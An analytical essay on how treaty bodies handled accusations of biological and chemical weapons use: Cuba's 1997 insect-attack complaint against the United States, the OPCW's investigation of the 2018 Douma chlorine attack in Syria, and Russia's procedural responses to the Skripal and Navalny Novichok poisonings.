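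Cuba's best point was that the pest appeared more than 600 km from eastern Cuba, the region nearest to the infested countries it listed (Haiti, the Dominican Republic and Jamaica). But Cuba's note also stated that the insect spreads mostly when people move seedlings, fruit and soil. The distance is therefore less suspicious than it would be if thrips mostly arrived under their own power, because a shipment of infested plants can start an outbreak wherever somebody unpacks it. Accidental introductions like this are common. *Invasion Biology of Thrips* (2005), a scientific review, cites a count of 55 thrips species that reached the Netherlands on traded produce between 1980 and 1993, and puts American border interceptions at about 1,000 specimens a year.

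### The American answer

The United States replied privately on 12 February 1997. It said that its pilot had seen the airliner below him and, unsure whether its crew had seen him, had used his smoke generator to mark his position. It also said that the smoke had vanished and no liquid had left the aircraft. When Cuba went public, the State Department called the charge "outrageous disinformation" (Davison, 1997, *Cuba accuses US of invasion*, *The Independent*). American officials added that all small aircraft of this type carried smoke generators and that the pesticide tank held extra fuel on long flights.

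American newspapers suggested that the outbreak was natural and that wind had carried the insects from Haiti, Jamaica or the Bahamas, according to *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1997), a Harvard Sussex Program quarterly that tracked chemical and biological weapons news. An origin in the Bahamas would weaken Cuba's argument from distance, because those islands lie to the north.

Cuba disputed the smoke explanation in June. Rodríguez Parrilla (1997), in *Letter dated 26 June 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Cuba*, wrote that international aviation rules did not mention smoke as a signal, that keeping the two aircraft apart was the controller's job, and that the pilot had never told the controller he was worried. Standard reference works did not list a smoke generator as equipment for this model. The main tanks held enough fuel for about six and a half hours and the trip took five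 and a half, so Rodríguez Parrilla saw no need to put fuel in the pesticide tank.

These are fair questions about the pilot's conduct, but an hour's reserve over open sea is not so large that carrying more fuel would be absurd. Rodríguez Parrilla also cited the flight request, which described a trip without payload, to show that the pesticide tank was empty. But an empty tank would have held no insects either, so Cuba had to accept the request as evidence that the tank held no fuel while rejecting it as evidence that the tank held no insects. Even if the smoke story was wrong, the mist could have been many things other than thrips.

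### How the meeting worked

Cuba approached the UN's disarmament commission in May, without result. On 30 June it asked Russia, one of the BWC's depositaries, to convene the treaty's members. It did not go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The United States was also a depositary, but it did not obstruct the request.

Some governments doubted whether the BWC covered insects at all. Zanders traces the doubt to a 1969 British draft of the treaty, which referred to disease caused by "infection or infestation", a phrase the final text left out (article for *CBRNe World*, also on his website, The Trench, 2022). The doubters, including the United States, agreed to hear the complaint without settling the question.

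An informal meeting on 31 July settled the arrangements, and the formal meeting opened in Geneva on 25 August, within the 60-day limit. The British ambassador Ian Soutar chaired it. Delegates elected six vice-chairs, from Brazil, Canada, Iran, the Netherlands, Nigeria and Russia, so that no bloc controlled the proceedings. The United Nations' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) lists 81 members as participants, although press and specialist accounts at the time gave 74 or 75.

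Cuba and the United States each had 30 minutes to present their evidence. Both then made a further statement, and other delegations commented. Cuba asked the meeting to create a mechanism to investigate its suspicions. The United States objected that it had already supplied the facts, and the meeting did not pursue the request. The full meeting sat on only two of the three days. Zanders found a UN memorandum showing that it incurred costs only on the first and last. On the second day, Soutar and the vice-chairs met to work out what to do.

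By the end, delegates disagreed about what a consultation was for. Some thought there had been too little time to resolve the matter. Others held that members had met their duty to consult by holding the meeting, whatever it concluded. As a compromise, governments could send written observations, including comments from their technical experts, by 27 September, and Soutar would report by the end of the year.

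Soutar's letter went out on 15 December. According to Zanders, it included submissions from 12 states and replies from Cuba and the United States. UNIDIR counts 13 submissions, but 12 is probably safer because it describes what was in the letter. On either count, more than 60 of the governments that attended submitted no written opinion.

According to a Miami Herald article on a study by the American biological weapons specialist Raymond Zilinskas, eight Western governments found the charge false or unproven, while China and Vietnam said they could not draw definite conclusions. The newspaper called these ten states a "review panel", but the meeting had appointed no such body. The ten were presumably among the states that had chosen to write.

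Soutar wrote that "it has not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", and blamed the subject's technical complexity and the passage of time, among other things. He added that members had met the requirements of Article V impartially and transparently, and that the experience showed how much they needed the inspection protocol then under negotiation. Some of the delay came from the procedure itself. Cuba had identified the insect ten months before his letter and had asked for a meeting nearly six months before it.

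### The tests nobody asked for

Cuba did not pursue its request for an investigative mechanism after the United States objected, and neither government sought other independent help that might have reduced the uncertainty. Cuba could have requested specialised assistance, and UNIDIR mentions the World Meteorological Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) as possible sources. Cuba could also have asked the UN Secretary-General to investigate, since it was alleging actual use. Lack of access had defeated the UN experts' investigation in Laos, but Cuba controlled the farms and could have let investigators in. The FAO had agreed to a $176,000 project to help Cuba fight the pest.

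Zanders points out that the United States did not propose an international investigation in Cuba or a genetic comparison of the insects. Cuba also did not challenge the United States to prove that the aircraft's spraying equipment could not disperse insects or their eggs.

Both governments' motives are a matter of guesswork, but each had something to lose from an investigation. Cuba had already announced "reliable evidence" of biological aggression, and a laboratory might have traced the insects to a neighbouring island. The United States did not need to prove anything as long as Cuba's case fell short. If it had asked for an investigation, it would have conceded that the charge deserved one, and it might have had to let foreigners examine its aircraft and anti-drug operation. Donald Mahley, who led the American delegation, told Schlein that there was no "exoneration to be done".

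A genetic comparison would have started with insects from several Cuban farms and from Haiti, Jamaica, the Bahamas and Asia. If the Cuban insects had closely matched those on a nearby island, ordinary spread would have looked much more likely. Several distinct lineages would have suggested repeated arrivals, which fit contaminated produce better than a single flight. A close match with a colony kept in an American laboratory, but with no known wild population, would have been alarming.

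Most of the possible results would have left room for argument, because an attacker could have collected insects in Jamaica and a trader could have brought them from Asia. No result from the insects alone could have shown that they had been on the aircraft. To show that, investigators would have needed to look for remains in its tank, question the pilot and ground crew, and check whether live thrips could survive the sprayer and the fall. The farm's purchase records and the day's wind readings would have been easier to obtain and perhaps as useful. These checks could have made one explanation much more likely than the other, but the delegates at the meeting tried none of them.

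### Two governments, two versions of the result

After the August session, Soutar told reporters that the meeting had verified two facts, the flight and the infestation, but could not draw "a direct causal link" between them. Cuba's deputy foreign minister, María de los Ángeles Flores, said her government was "satisfied" with how the meeting had handled its complaint, which would now be investigated further. Mahley called the charge baseless and said nobody had challenged the information he presented. The British magazine Farmers Weekly, citing the *Financial Times*, went further than Soutar and reported Cuba's claims as dismissed in *UN dismisses Cubas bio-warfare claims* (1997).

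These statements are all consistent with an inconclusive meeting. Cuba could point out that dozens of governments had come to hear its complaint, and the United States could point out that the meeting had not found the complaint proven.

UNIDIR judges the process a procedural success because both countries had their say and Cuba chose not to take the matter further. It also considers the balanced group of vice-chairs, the one-month limit for observations and the chance to answer them worth copying. Zanders concludes that the meeting worked as "conflict management", in which the two sides more or less agreed to disagree. This is an achievement between such hostile governments. Cuba got a hearing that was closed to the public and had no vote that could humiliate either side, and the dispute became less urgent while the diplomats exchanged papers.

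The meeting added little to the evidence that Cuba and the United States had already published. Cuba's charge seems much more likely to have been false than true, because the dating was imprecise and thrips travel easily, yet Cuba faced almost no consequences for making such a grave accusation. If the charge was true, the United States had attacked its neighbour's food supply and gone unpunished. Zilinskas warned that false charges of this kind could make biological and chemical weapons harder to control.

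Circumstances also helped keep the dispute calm. Cuba and the United States were not at war, the alleged weapon had killed nobody, and neither government seemed eager to prolong the argument. The meeting did little to build trust between them. In 2002 the United States began accusing Cuba of having its own biological weapons capability. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on weapons threats, the United States produced no hard evidence. BWC members did not revisit the rules for consultative meetings, so when Russia called the second one in 2022, they had no better way to check what the two sides told them.

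## Chemical attacks in Syria and the fight over who may name the culprit

Cuba's complaint ended without a finding because nobody investigated it. In the Syrian civil war, OPCW inspectors took samples, interviewed survivors and repeatedly found that someone had used chemical weapons. Syria and its ally Russia denied that the government was responsible, and later disputed the OPCW's right to say who was.

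In 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area east of Damascus, and reportedly killed hundreds of people. A UN team confirmed that sarin had been used but had no mandate to say who had fired the rockets. Weeks after the attack, under threat of American air strikes, President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the CWC. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and gave them up for destruction.

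### The joint investigators and three Russian vetoes

Reports soon followed that helicopters were dropping barrels of chlorine on rebel-held towns. Syria could lawfully keep chlorine for industry, but not use it as a weapon. In 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether such attacks had happened. The mission had no authority to say who had carried them out.

The Security Council filled that gap in August 2015 by creating the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a UN and OPCW body that could name those responsible for attacks the mission had confirmed. Russia voted for it. The joint investigators blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard gas. In October 2017 they also held the government responsible for a sarin attack that had killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Part of their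 evidence was that impurities in the sarin matched a precursor from Syria's stockpile.

Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate on 24 October 2017, two days before they delivered that report, saying that the Council should read the report first. After reading it, Russia objected that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had taken no samples at the airbase from which the bomber had allegedly flown. These were real weaknesses and reasons to want a better investigation. But Russia vetoed two more extensions, on 16 and 17 November, and the mandate lapsed, leaving the Council with no investigation. Each of the three draft resolutions received at least 11 of the Council's 15 votes.

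Military analysts whom the OPCW (2023) consulted noticed that reports of chemical attacks rose in early 2018, after the joint body closed. They called this a possible correlation. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because the government was also stepping up its offensive around Damascus at the time.

### The OPCW gets its own attribution team

CWC members then turned to the Conference of the States Parties, where Russia had no veto. On 27 June 2018, a special session voted 82 to 24, above the required two-thirds majority, to let the OPCW identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria.

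The new Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019, could take up attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed but the joint body had not settled. It cannot convict anyone, compel anyone to hand over evidence, or make a final finding that a state has broken the treaty. The treaty's members still make that finding.

Russia maintained that the vote was unlawful because the CWC does not give the OPCW the power to assign blame. The Conference answered that the treaty makes it responsible for reviewing compliance, and that it had asked the staff only for facts on which members could act. The Conference's reading seems better, but Russia's argument has some merit, because members had to stretch the inspectors' duty to report clues about a weapon's origin into a mandate to name the culprit. The disagreement also had a practical use, since a government that considers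 a team illegal has a reason to refuse it access and can later complain that the team never visited the scene.

### Douma: two weeks without access

By April 2018 Douma, about 10 km from Damascus, was the last rebel-held town in Ghouta, which government forces had besieged for five years. Talks on the town's surrender broke down on 6 April and heavy bombing resumed. On the evening of 7 April people in an apartment block began choking, and 43 of them died. A yellow industrial gas cylinder lay over a hole in the building's roof terrace. Rescuers found a second cylinder on a bed beneath a damaged roof, in an empty building about 400 metres away. The rebels agreed to surrender the next morning.

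Syria and Russia argued that the government would have gained nothing from using gas. But people with inside knowledge of the negotiations told the OPCW's attribution team that the pressure on civilians after the attack had played a key part in the rebels' decision to give up.

On 9 April Russian officers visited the apartment block, and Russia's defence ministry announced that its representatives had found no sign of chemical weapons. The next day Syria asked the OPCW to investigate, and Russia promised to help, according to a leaked draft report published by the investigative website Bellingcat (2020). The inspectors reached Damascus on 14 April. That day, before they had begun to examine the attack, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian military sites in retaliation for it.

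The team could not enter Douma until 21 April, a delay the OPCW (2018) attributed to "the security situation". UN security staff had to arrange each visit with the Syrian authorities and the Russian military police, who by then controlled the town. The inspectors saw the cylinder on the roof 14 days after the attack and the one on the bed after 18 days.

Chlorine gas reacts with its surroundings and disappears within hours, so the inspectors could look only for the compounds it had left behind. The dead had already been buried. The OPCW proposed exhuming them, and Syria replied on 4 May with a list of conditions, but the OPCW dropped the idea because so much time had passed. There were also signs of tampering at the site, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack*.

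### The 2019 report and the questions it could not answer

On 1 March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon in Douma. It found no nerve agents and thought the gas might have come from the two cylinders. It had interviewed 39 witnesses and sent 44 of its 129 samples for analysis. Three outside experts had calculated that falling cylinders could have caused the damage.

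Russia rejected the report and said that the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer rescue organisation, had staged the attack, according to The National's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma* (2019). In its detailed objections, which the OPCW (2019) published with its replies, Russia argued that people had carried the cylinders into the buildings. It did not challenge the finding that there might have been chlorine on the cylinders.

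The mission was badly placed to respond to Russia's complete story of what had happened in Douma. Its mandate stopped it from offering a rival one, because explaining how the cylinders had arrived would have come close to saying who had brought them. Russia wrote that no helicopter would fly low enough over a battlefield, and the OPCW replied that its report made no assumption about helicopters. Russia also concluded that someone had placed the cylinders by hand, and the OPCW replied that the report did not discuss the matter.

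The OPCW answered some of Russia's other objections better. Russia cited traces of the explosive TNT near the bed as proof that a shell had made the hole in the roof. The OPCW answered that TNT had turned up in 20 samples from both buildings, as expected after weeks of bombardment. On other points its replies were thin. Russia noted that the two designated laboratories had tested the same 33 environmental samples and had agreed on a chlorinated compound in only one. The OPCW replied only that it considered each laboratory's findings factual. Russia also asked how chlorine leaking through a 3 cm opening into a well-ventilated top floor could have killed people mostly on the first and second floors, which the mission had not tried to work out.

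Syria also complained that 26 of the 39 witnesses had spoken to the mission outside the country and that nobody knew who they were. Russia had brought Douma residents to The Hague in April 2018 to say that there had been no chemical attack, and accused the mission of ignoring them. The OPCW would neither confirm nor deny that it had interviewed any particular person. That policy protected people who might face reprisals, but it left outsiders unable to judge the testimony.

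### The inspectors who disagreed

In May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of mostly British academics, published a leaked OPCW document called "Engineering Assessment". It concluded that both cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Russia had argued the same, and now had support from inside the OPCW.

The OPCW hired outside investigators, who interviewed 29 people. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) gives their findings and refers to two former employees as Inspectors A and B. Inspector A, who wrote the assessment, was not a member of the Fact-Finding Mission but had supported it from Damascus. He took measurements at one site and helped process the cylinders. When his superior told him to stop contacting outside companies, he secretly recruited university professors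 and gave them a memory stick of highly confidential files. Inspector B belonged to the mission but never left its Damascus command post, because he had not finished the training for field work. He raised concerns about the draft interim report, then agreed in writing to the version the OPCW released in July 2018, and left in August.

Both inspectors had stopped working on the case about seven months before the final report, and the mission did most of its analysis in those months. Inspector A had not seen the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the outside experts' work on the cylinders. The leak investigators found serious breaches of confidentiality but could not establish who had leaked the document. Neither inspector cooperated with them.

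All this is a good reason to treat the assessment as one employee's view based on partial evidence. It does not show that his engineering was wrong, because the inquiry was about secrecy. The OPCW published its detailed technical answer only in January 2023, more than three and a half years after the leak. Russia took advantage of the delay by convening an informal meeting of Security Council members in January 2020, where the employee set out his doubts by video.

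The dissenters' best argument concerned the cylinder on the bed. It had supposedly smashed through a reinforced concrete roof, yet its valve was intact, the floor had no hole, and the bed was not directly under the opening. It also pointed in the opposite direction from how it must have hit the roof. The assessment found no circumstances that would explain this.

The OPCW's later experts called it "conceivable" that the cylinder lost most of its speed in the roof, struck the floor gently, turned over and bounced onto the bed. Their explanation of how it fitted through the hole was more convincing. The hole was 166 cm long, and the cylinder in its metal frame had measured 167.5 cm, but the impact had crumpled the frame to about 150 cm, so it could have fitted through. The bounce remains the weakest part of the official account. Somebody could also have moved the cylinder after it landed, which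 would be tampering but would not mean that the attack was staged.

The assessment's case about the roof cylinder was much weaker. The assessment assumed a fall of at least 500 metres and calculated that the cylinder should then have gone through the terrace. Since it had not, the assessment inferred that someone had put it there. The OPCW's experts pointed out that the assessment gave no reason for the 500 metres, and that its result fitted a lower drop equally well.

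Doubts about the victims' symptoms were more serious. WikiLeaks published minutes of a June 2018 meeting at which toxicologists had told OPCW staff that the symptoms did not match chlorine. People had collapsed quickly, some foaming at the mouth, in a building they might have been expected to flee once they smelled the gas. McKeigue, Miller and Robinson's *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* also criticised the mission's method, saying that the mission had merged all the testimony into one account without analysing the discrepancies and had considered no competing explanation. The second charge is slightly overstated, because the mission had considered whether an explosion made the hole in the terrace. But it had not tested the claim of staging as a whole, which the team that took over the case did.

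### What the attribution team tested

The team reported on 27 January 2023. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter, under the control of an elite army unit called the Tiger Forces, had dropped both cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40 on 7 April 2018.

"Reasonable grounds" is the usual standard for international commissions of inquiry. It requires a sufficient and reliable body of information, which is less than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal courts. The team had statements from 66 witnesses, data on 70 samples and help from ten outside experts, several of whom had never worked on the case before.

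The OPCW sorted the possible explanations into four groups. Someone might have brought chemical weapons to the sites and released them there, dropped them from the air, or launched them from the ground. Or there might have been no chemical attack, and someone added chemicals afterwards to fake one. Syria and Russia gave this last explanation, and the OPCW broke it down into separate claims that experts could check.

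| Alternative explanation | Main evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Someone spread household bleach | The traces followed the path of a heavy gas and included a compound that chemists have not known bleach to produce |
| The traces came from old pesticide | The pesticide's main ingredient was missing |
| People carried the cylinders in | Each weighed nearly 300 kg with its frame, and they would have had to climb narrow stairs in two buildings under bombardment |
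| The cylinders fell from neighbouring buildings | No taller building stood next to the apartment block; at the empty building the drop was only about 15 metres, too short to break the roof |
| A shell or explosive charge made the holes | The damage did not match an explosion |
| The victims died elsewhere | Witnesses and verified images showed no wounds |

The chemical evidence is the strongest. Concrete contains phenols, which chlorine attaches to one atom at a time. Both bleach and chlorine gas can add up to three atoms. Each addition makes the next one harder, and the team's chemist concluded that a fourth requires chlorine gas in high concentration. A laboratory found the four-atom compound in concrete from the room under the roof cylinder. There was a three-atom compound at the edge of the hole, only one-atom and two-atom compounds across the street, and no reportable amount in a control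 sample from 20 metres away. Anyone faking this with bleach would have had to prepare several strengths and apply each in the right place.

One link in that chain is open to criticism. A third party, not the inspectors, collected the concrete with the four-atom compound the day after the attack, and it reached a designated laboratory only on 24 July. The team says it reconstructed the chain of custody for those months, but outsiders have to take its word for that.

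The finding does not depend on this sample. The inspectors found the same compound in a pillow cover and chips of wall paint that they took from the bedroom themselves. They also took conifer wood from the basement of the apartment block and from the bed in the other building. Both pieces contained two compounds that chlorine gas produces together and no other single chemical does. Scientists had not described this signature before the Douma investigation, so it is hard to see how anyone could have planned to fake it. After the rebels left, Syrian and Russian forces controlled the town, and they had no reason to plant evidence of chlorine.

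The team also answered Russia's question about the lower floors. Chlorine is about two and a half times as heavy as air, and two independent computer models showed it sinking through the building, reaching deadly levels on the second floor within 60 seconds and on every floor within three minutes. Many residents were sheltering from bombs in the basement. Some followed the standard advice for gas attacks and went upstairs, towards the source. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, said that both the basement and the upper floors "were lethal places to stay", according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*.

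A toxicologist new to the case judged the symptoms consistent with a sudden, very large dose of chlorine. The team admitted that none of the symptoms was unique to chlorine, so the medical evidence supports the chemical evidence but could not replace it. The team's argument from the stiffness of the bodies is weaker, because it only places the deaths no more than 9 to 16 hours before rescuers carried the bodies out in the early hours of 8 April, so people could have died earlier on the 7th. The absence of wounds is stronger evidence than the stiffness.

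### How low the helicopter flew

Readers can check Russia's objection about height with school physics. Russia maintained that Syrian helicopters stayed above 2,000 metres over towns. Without air resistance, an object that falls from a height *h* reaches a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. From 2,000 metres, that is about 198 metres per second, close to Russia's own figure of 200. A cylinder falling that fast would have destroyed far more than a roof.

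The team's experts estimated the helicopter's height from the damage. The cylinder that ended up on the bed had hit the roof almost flat, at 50 to 60 metres per second, or somewhat faster if the concrete was unusually strong. A fall of 175 metres gives a speed of 59 metres per second without air resistance and about 55 with it. A fall of roughly 1,000 metres gives 125 metres per second, and at that speed the cylinder would have damaged the bedroom floor as well. The experts therefore put the helicopter at least 140 metres above the roof but below 1,000. They could not set an upper limit for the roof cylinder, because it might have hit a wall first.

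Both sides therefore agreed that a cylinder dropped from 2,000 metres could not have caused this damage. The dispute was over whether a crew would have flown lower, and Russia said a helicopter at 200 metres would certainly have been shot down. The risk was real, but the sun had set by 18:59, and a crew under orders might have accepted it.

The experts also simulated almost 80,000 falls. In one pair, a cylinder that left the helicopter at an angle of 101 degrees landed flat, and one that left at 105 degrees landed nose first. The same helicopter could therefore have dropped both cylinders from the same height. But the model is too sensitive to small changes in angle to predict how any particular cylinder would land, so it can show only that the official account is physically possible.

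Flight records did more to connect the attack to the government. Five Mi-8/17 transport helicopters left Dumayr airbase, 32 km away, between 19:00 and 19:23, and observers recorded five over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38. Only the Syrian and Russian air forces controlled that airspace. Both flew this type of helicopter, and Russian forces shared the base. The team named Syria because several sources said that the Tiger Forces had seven of these helicopters at Dumayr, and because it found no conclusive information that anyone else was flying them. Its conclusion that the helicopter was Syrian is therefore somewhat less secure than its conclusion that the chlorine came from a helicopter.

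Syria refused the team access to the sites and did not answer a request in December 2021 for evidence or a meeting. Russia answered a similar request by repeating that the team was illegal. Syria had taken the cylinders away in 2018, saying that it was investigating who had used them, but never shared any results. In July 2021 it wrote to the OPCW that an air strike had destroyed them the month before. In the letter, Syria called them "the two chlorine cylinders", although its official position was that there had been no chlorine attack.

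### Suspension, and what came out after Assad fell

Members had already punished Syria over earlier attacks. In April 2020 the attribution team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. That July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons involved. The motion received 29 votes, one more than it needed, with 3 against and 9 abstentions. Syria did not comply. On 21 April 2021, days after the team blamed Syria for another attack, the Conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend the country's rights to vote and hold office in the OPCW. Another 34 members, mostly from outside Europe and North America, abstained.

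The OPCW had never suspended a member's rights before. The penalty was mild, because it took away Syria's vote in meetings but did not force it to give up weapons or open sites. The Syrian government kept denying that it had used chemical weapons until rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

That month, medical workers from Douma told Agence France-Presse that Assad's security officials had pressured them into denying the chemical attack, including to the OPCW's investigators. The attribution team had heard in general terms about threats against doctors, nurses and rescuers, but it had not relied on those reports in naming the culprit. The new accounts weaken the testimony that Russia had accused the OPCW of neglecting. They also call for some caution, because by then it was dangerous to be seen as a supporter of the old government.

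The new authorities opened the country to inspectors, and chemical weapons that Assad's government had never declared were found. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014. Syria's state news agency also describes the weapons as previously undeclared (Hammoud, 2026, *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*). The OPCW's confirmation matters more, because the agency belongs to a government that has reason to discredit its predecessor.

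On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). The decision cited a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, 2026, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*). In November the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's cooperation in destroying the weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

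The hidden bombs show that Assad's government lied to the OPCW about its arsenal, which makes its other denials harder to believe. Investigators can't tell from them who attacked Douma, because the weapons used there were industrial cylinders rather than military bombs. Inspectors can now visit the buildings, but the cylinders are lost and any traces are more than eight years old. Flight logs from Dumayr, orders to the Tiger Forces or testimony from the helicopter crews could still settle whose aircraft dropped the cylinders and who gave the order. Much of that evidence would now come from a government led by Assad's former enemies, so investigators will need to show where each document came from and prove that nobody has altered it.

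## The Salisbury and Navalny poisonings: how an accused state uses the procedures

Syria's government mostly responded to accusations by keeping investigators out. Russia has made much more use of the CWC's procedures. Britain accused it of poisoning Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. Several Western governments then accused it of poisoning the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in Siberia in August 2020. Both cases involved Novichok, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. Russia denied the accusations, called an OPCW meeting, offered to help investigate, and sent its accusers questions subject to the treaty's ten-day deadline for answers.

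### Britain names Russia, and the OPCW confirms the poison

Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer, Nicholas Bailey, needed hospital treatment after the attack on 4 March. Eight days later Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, she relied on Porton Down's identification of the agent, on Russia's past production of it and continuing ability to make it, and on Russia's record of assassinations. A laboratory could check only the first of these.

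Britain then asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), the team worked in Salisbury from 21 to 23 March. It checked the three patients' identity documents, took their blood, and collected its own samples from places that might still be contaminated. It also took portions of the samples British officials had collected, so that designated laboratories could compare the results. On 12 April the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison but did not say who had made it.

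The poison was almost free of impurities, which suggests that a skilled chemist made it. Its purity also left investigators little to trace. At Khan Shaykhun, by contrast, impurities had helped connect the sarin to Syria's stockpile. That summer the same chemical poisoned two more people in nearby Amesbury, one of whom, Dawn Sturgess, died. The UK government told the OPCW's Executive Council that in December 2025 a British public inquiry found Russia responsible for her death.

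### An offer to investigate together

Russia acted before the laboratory results were in. At the end of March it sent Britain 14 questions, including whether Britain had developed Novichok agents, and sent more questions to France and the OPCW. It also proposed using the consultation procedure in Article IX, according to the arms control researchers Meier and Kelle (2021). Then it called a special meeting of the Executive Council for 4 April and proposed that Russia and Britain investigate the poisoning jointly.

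Russia argued that the OPCW was working at Britain's request and had not invited Russia to take part. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that Britain called Russia's proposal for a joint investigation "perverse". A government accused on secret evidence can reasonably ask to see it, and May had named Russia before any outside body had tested the samples. But a joint investigation would have let the main suspect study the evidence against it and refuse to agree to any conclusion it disliked. The OPCW was also about to give every member, including Russia, a classified report with the name and structure of the poison.

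The proposal needed 28 votes. It got 6, with 15 members voting against, 17 abstaining, 2 absent and 1 not entitled to vote, according to the UK government (2018). China, Azerbaijan, Sudan, Algeria and Iran voted with Russia.

According to the Indian news site The Wire, Russia's OPCW ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, then claimed that more than half the Council had refused to support the British and American position. He was adding the abstentions to Russia's six votes, for a total of 23 out of 41. By the same method, 32 of the 41 members had failed to support Russia. Russia risked little by making the offer, since it could present a refusal as a sign that Britain had something to hide.

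### The BZ claim and how control samples work

Two days after the OPCW confirmed Britain's finding, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced a result that seemed to undermine it. He said Moscow had received confidential information from Spiez, a Swiss laboratory that had analysed the Salisbury samples. He said the laboratory had found BZ, a drug that incapacitates people by making them delirious, and one of its chemical precursors. According to PBS, he added that NATO countries had kept BZ in their arsenals, but the Soviet Union and Russia had never developed it.

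The OPCW had put the precursor in a control sample. It includes these samples, whose contents it already knows, when it sends material to designated laboratories, so that it can check the laboratories' work.

Suppose a laboratory receives three coded vials of soil: one from a victim's doorstep, one of clean soil, and one of clean soil to which OPCW chemists have added a small amount of an unrelated chemical. In this blind test, the analysts do not know which vial is which, so they cannot steer their results towards an expected answer. If they report poison in the clean soil, they have contaminated it or misread their instruments. If they miss the added chemical, they might also have missed a real poison. Using an unrelated chemical means that nobody will mistake it for the suspected nerve agent if some gets into the doorstep sample.

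A laboratory that tests its samples correctly will therefore report a chemical that was never at the crime scene. The OPCW knows that this chemical came from the control sample and sets that result aside. Anyone who quotes the result without mentioning the control can make it look like a suppressed discovery.

On 18 April the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, told the Executive Council that the BZ precursor had been in the control sample. The OPCW said the precursor had "nothing to do with the samples collected" in Salisbury (The Moscow Times, 2018). The Russian foreign ministry remained sceptical.

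Spiez could not correct Lavrov in the meantime. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) reports that the laboratory's spokesman, Andreas Bucher, told Russian media that its OPCW contract bound it to confidentiality and that it could neither confirm nor deny anything. That rule protects laboratories from political pressure, but here it left the claim without an authoritative answer for four days. Russia has an OPCW-certified laboratory, so its chemists surely knew about control samples. Whether any of them had warned Lavrov is unknown. His claim was persuasive only to people who did not know about such controls, and most of those who heard him had no reason to know.

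### Navalny: five laboratories and two sets of questions

Navalny fell ill on a domestic flight on 20 August 2020. He spent two days in a hospital in Omsk before an air ambulance took him to the Charité hospital in Berlin. By 3 September German military chemists had identified a Novichok agent, and French and Swedish laboratories soon corroborated the finding, according to the US-based Arms Control Association.

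Germany asked the OPCW for help on 4 September. Two days later an OPCW team confirmed Navalny's identity in intensive care and watched hospital staff take his blood and urine. The team kept the samples under its own chain of custody and sent them to two designated laboratories, which found a cholinesterase inhibitor, a substance that blocks an enzyme the nerves need. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020) explained that the substance resembled two groups of chemicals that CWC members had added to the treaty's control list in 2019, but was not itself on the list. The poisoning was still unlawful, because the CWC bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon.

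Russia invoked Article IX first. Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days* reported that in late September 2020 Russia demanded that Germany hand over all its information within ten days. On 1 October Russia also asked the OPCW to consider sending experts to work with Russian specialists. The Director-General, now Fernando Arias, offered to send a team at short notice if Navalny agreed to let it see his medical file and the samples held in Russia. Russia and the OPCW never agreed on the terms.

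A year later, 45 states put four questions to Russia, asking what it had done about the poisoning and why it would not accept the OPCW's usual terms for a visit (Quinn 2021, *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*). Meier and Kelle note that the 45 chose the least confrontational approach open to them. The states presented the matter as a possible failure to enforce the ban inside Russia and did not formally accuse the Russian state of using a chemical weapon.

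Russia replied on 7 October with more than 230 pages, mostly old correspondence, and a list of its own questions for Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the OPCW. Shulgin called this a "worthy and legally calibrated response". Germany objected that it answered none of the four questions. The four governments replied to Russia's list on 18 October. On 2 November, Russia's delegation to the OPCW dismissed their replies as "bereft of substance" in its *Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Eighth Session* (2021).

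### Which Russian complaints had substance

Russia's best complaint was that the summary the OPCW circulated in the Navalny case left out the poison's name and structure. In the Salisbury case, members could read both in the classified report. Russia says that Germany insisted on removing the formula from the published text. Meduza (2021) reported that when Russia asked for the formula, Sweden referred the question to Germany. By Russia's account, Germany referred it to the OPCW and its published report. Russian chemists could not check the identification without knowing what the substance was. Caution about publishing the formula of a new nerve agent is understandable, but Germany could have let the OPCW show the full results in confidence to chemists from several uninvolved countries.

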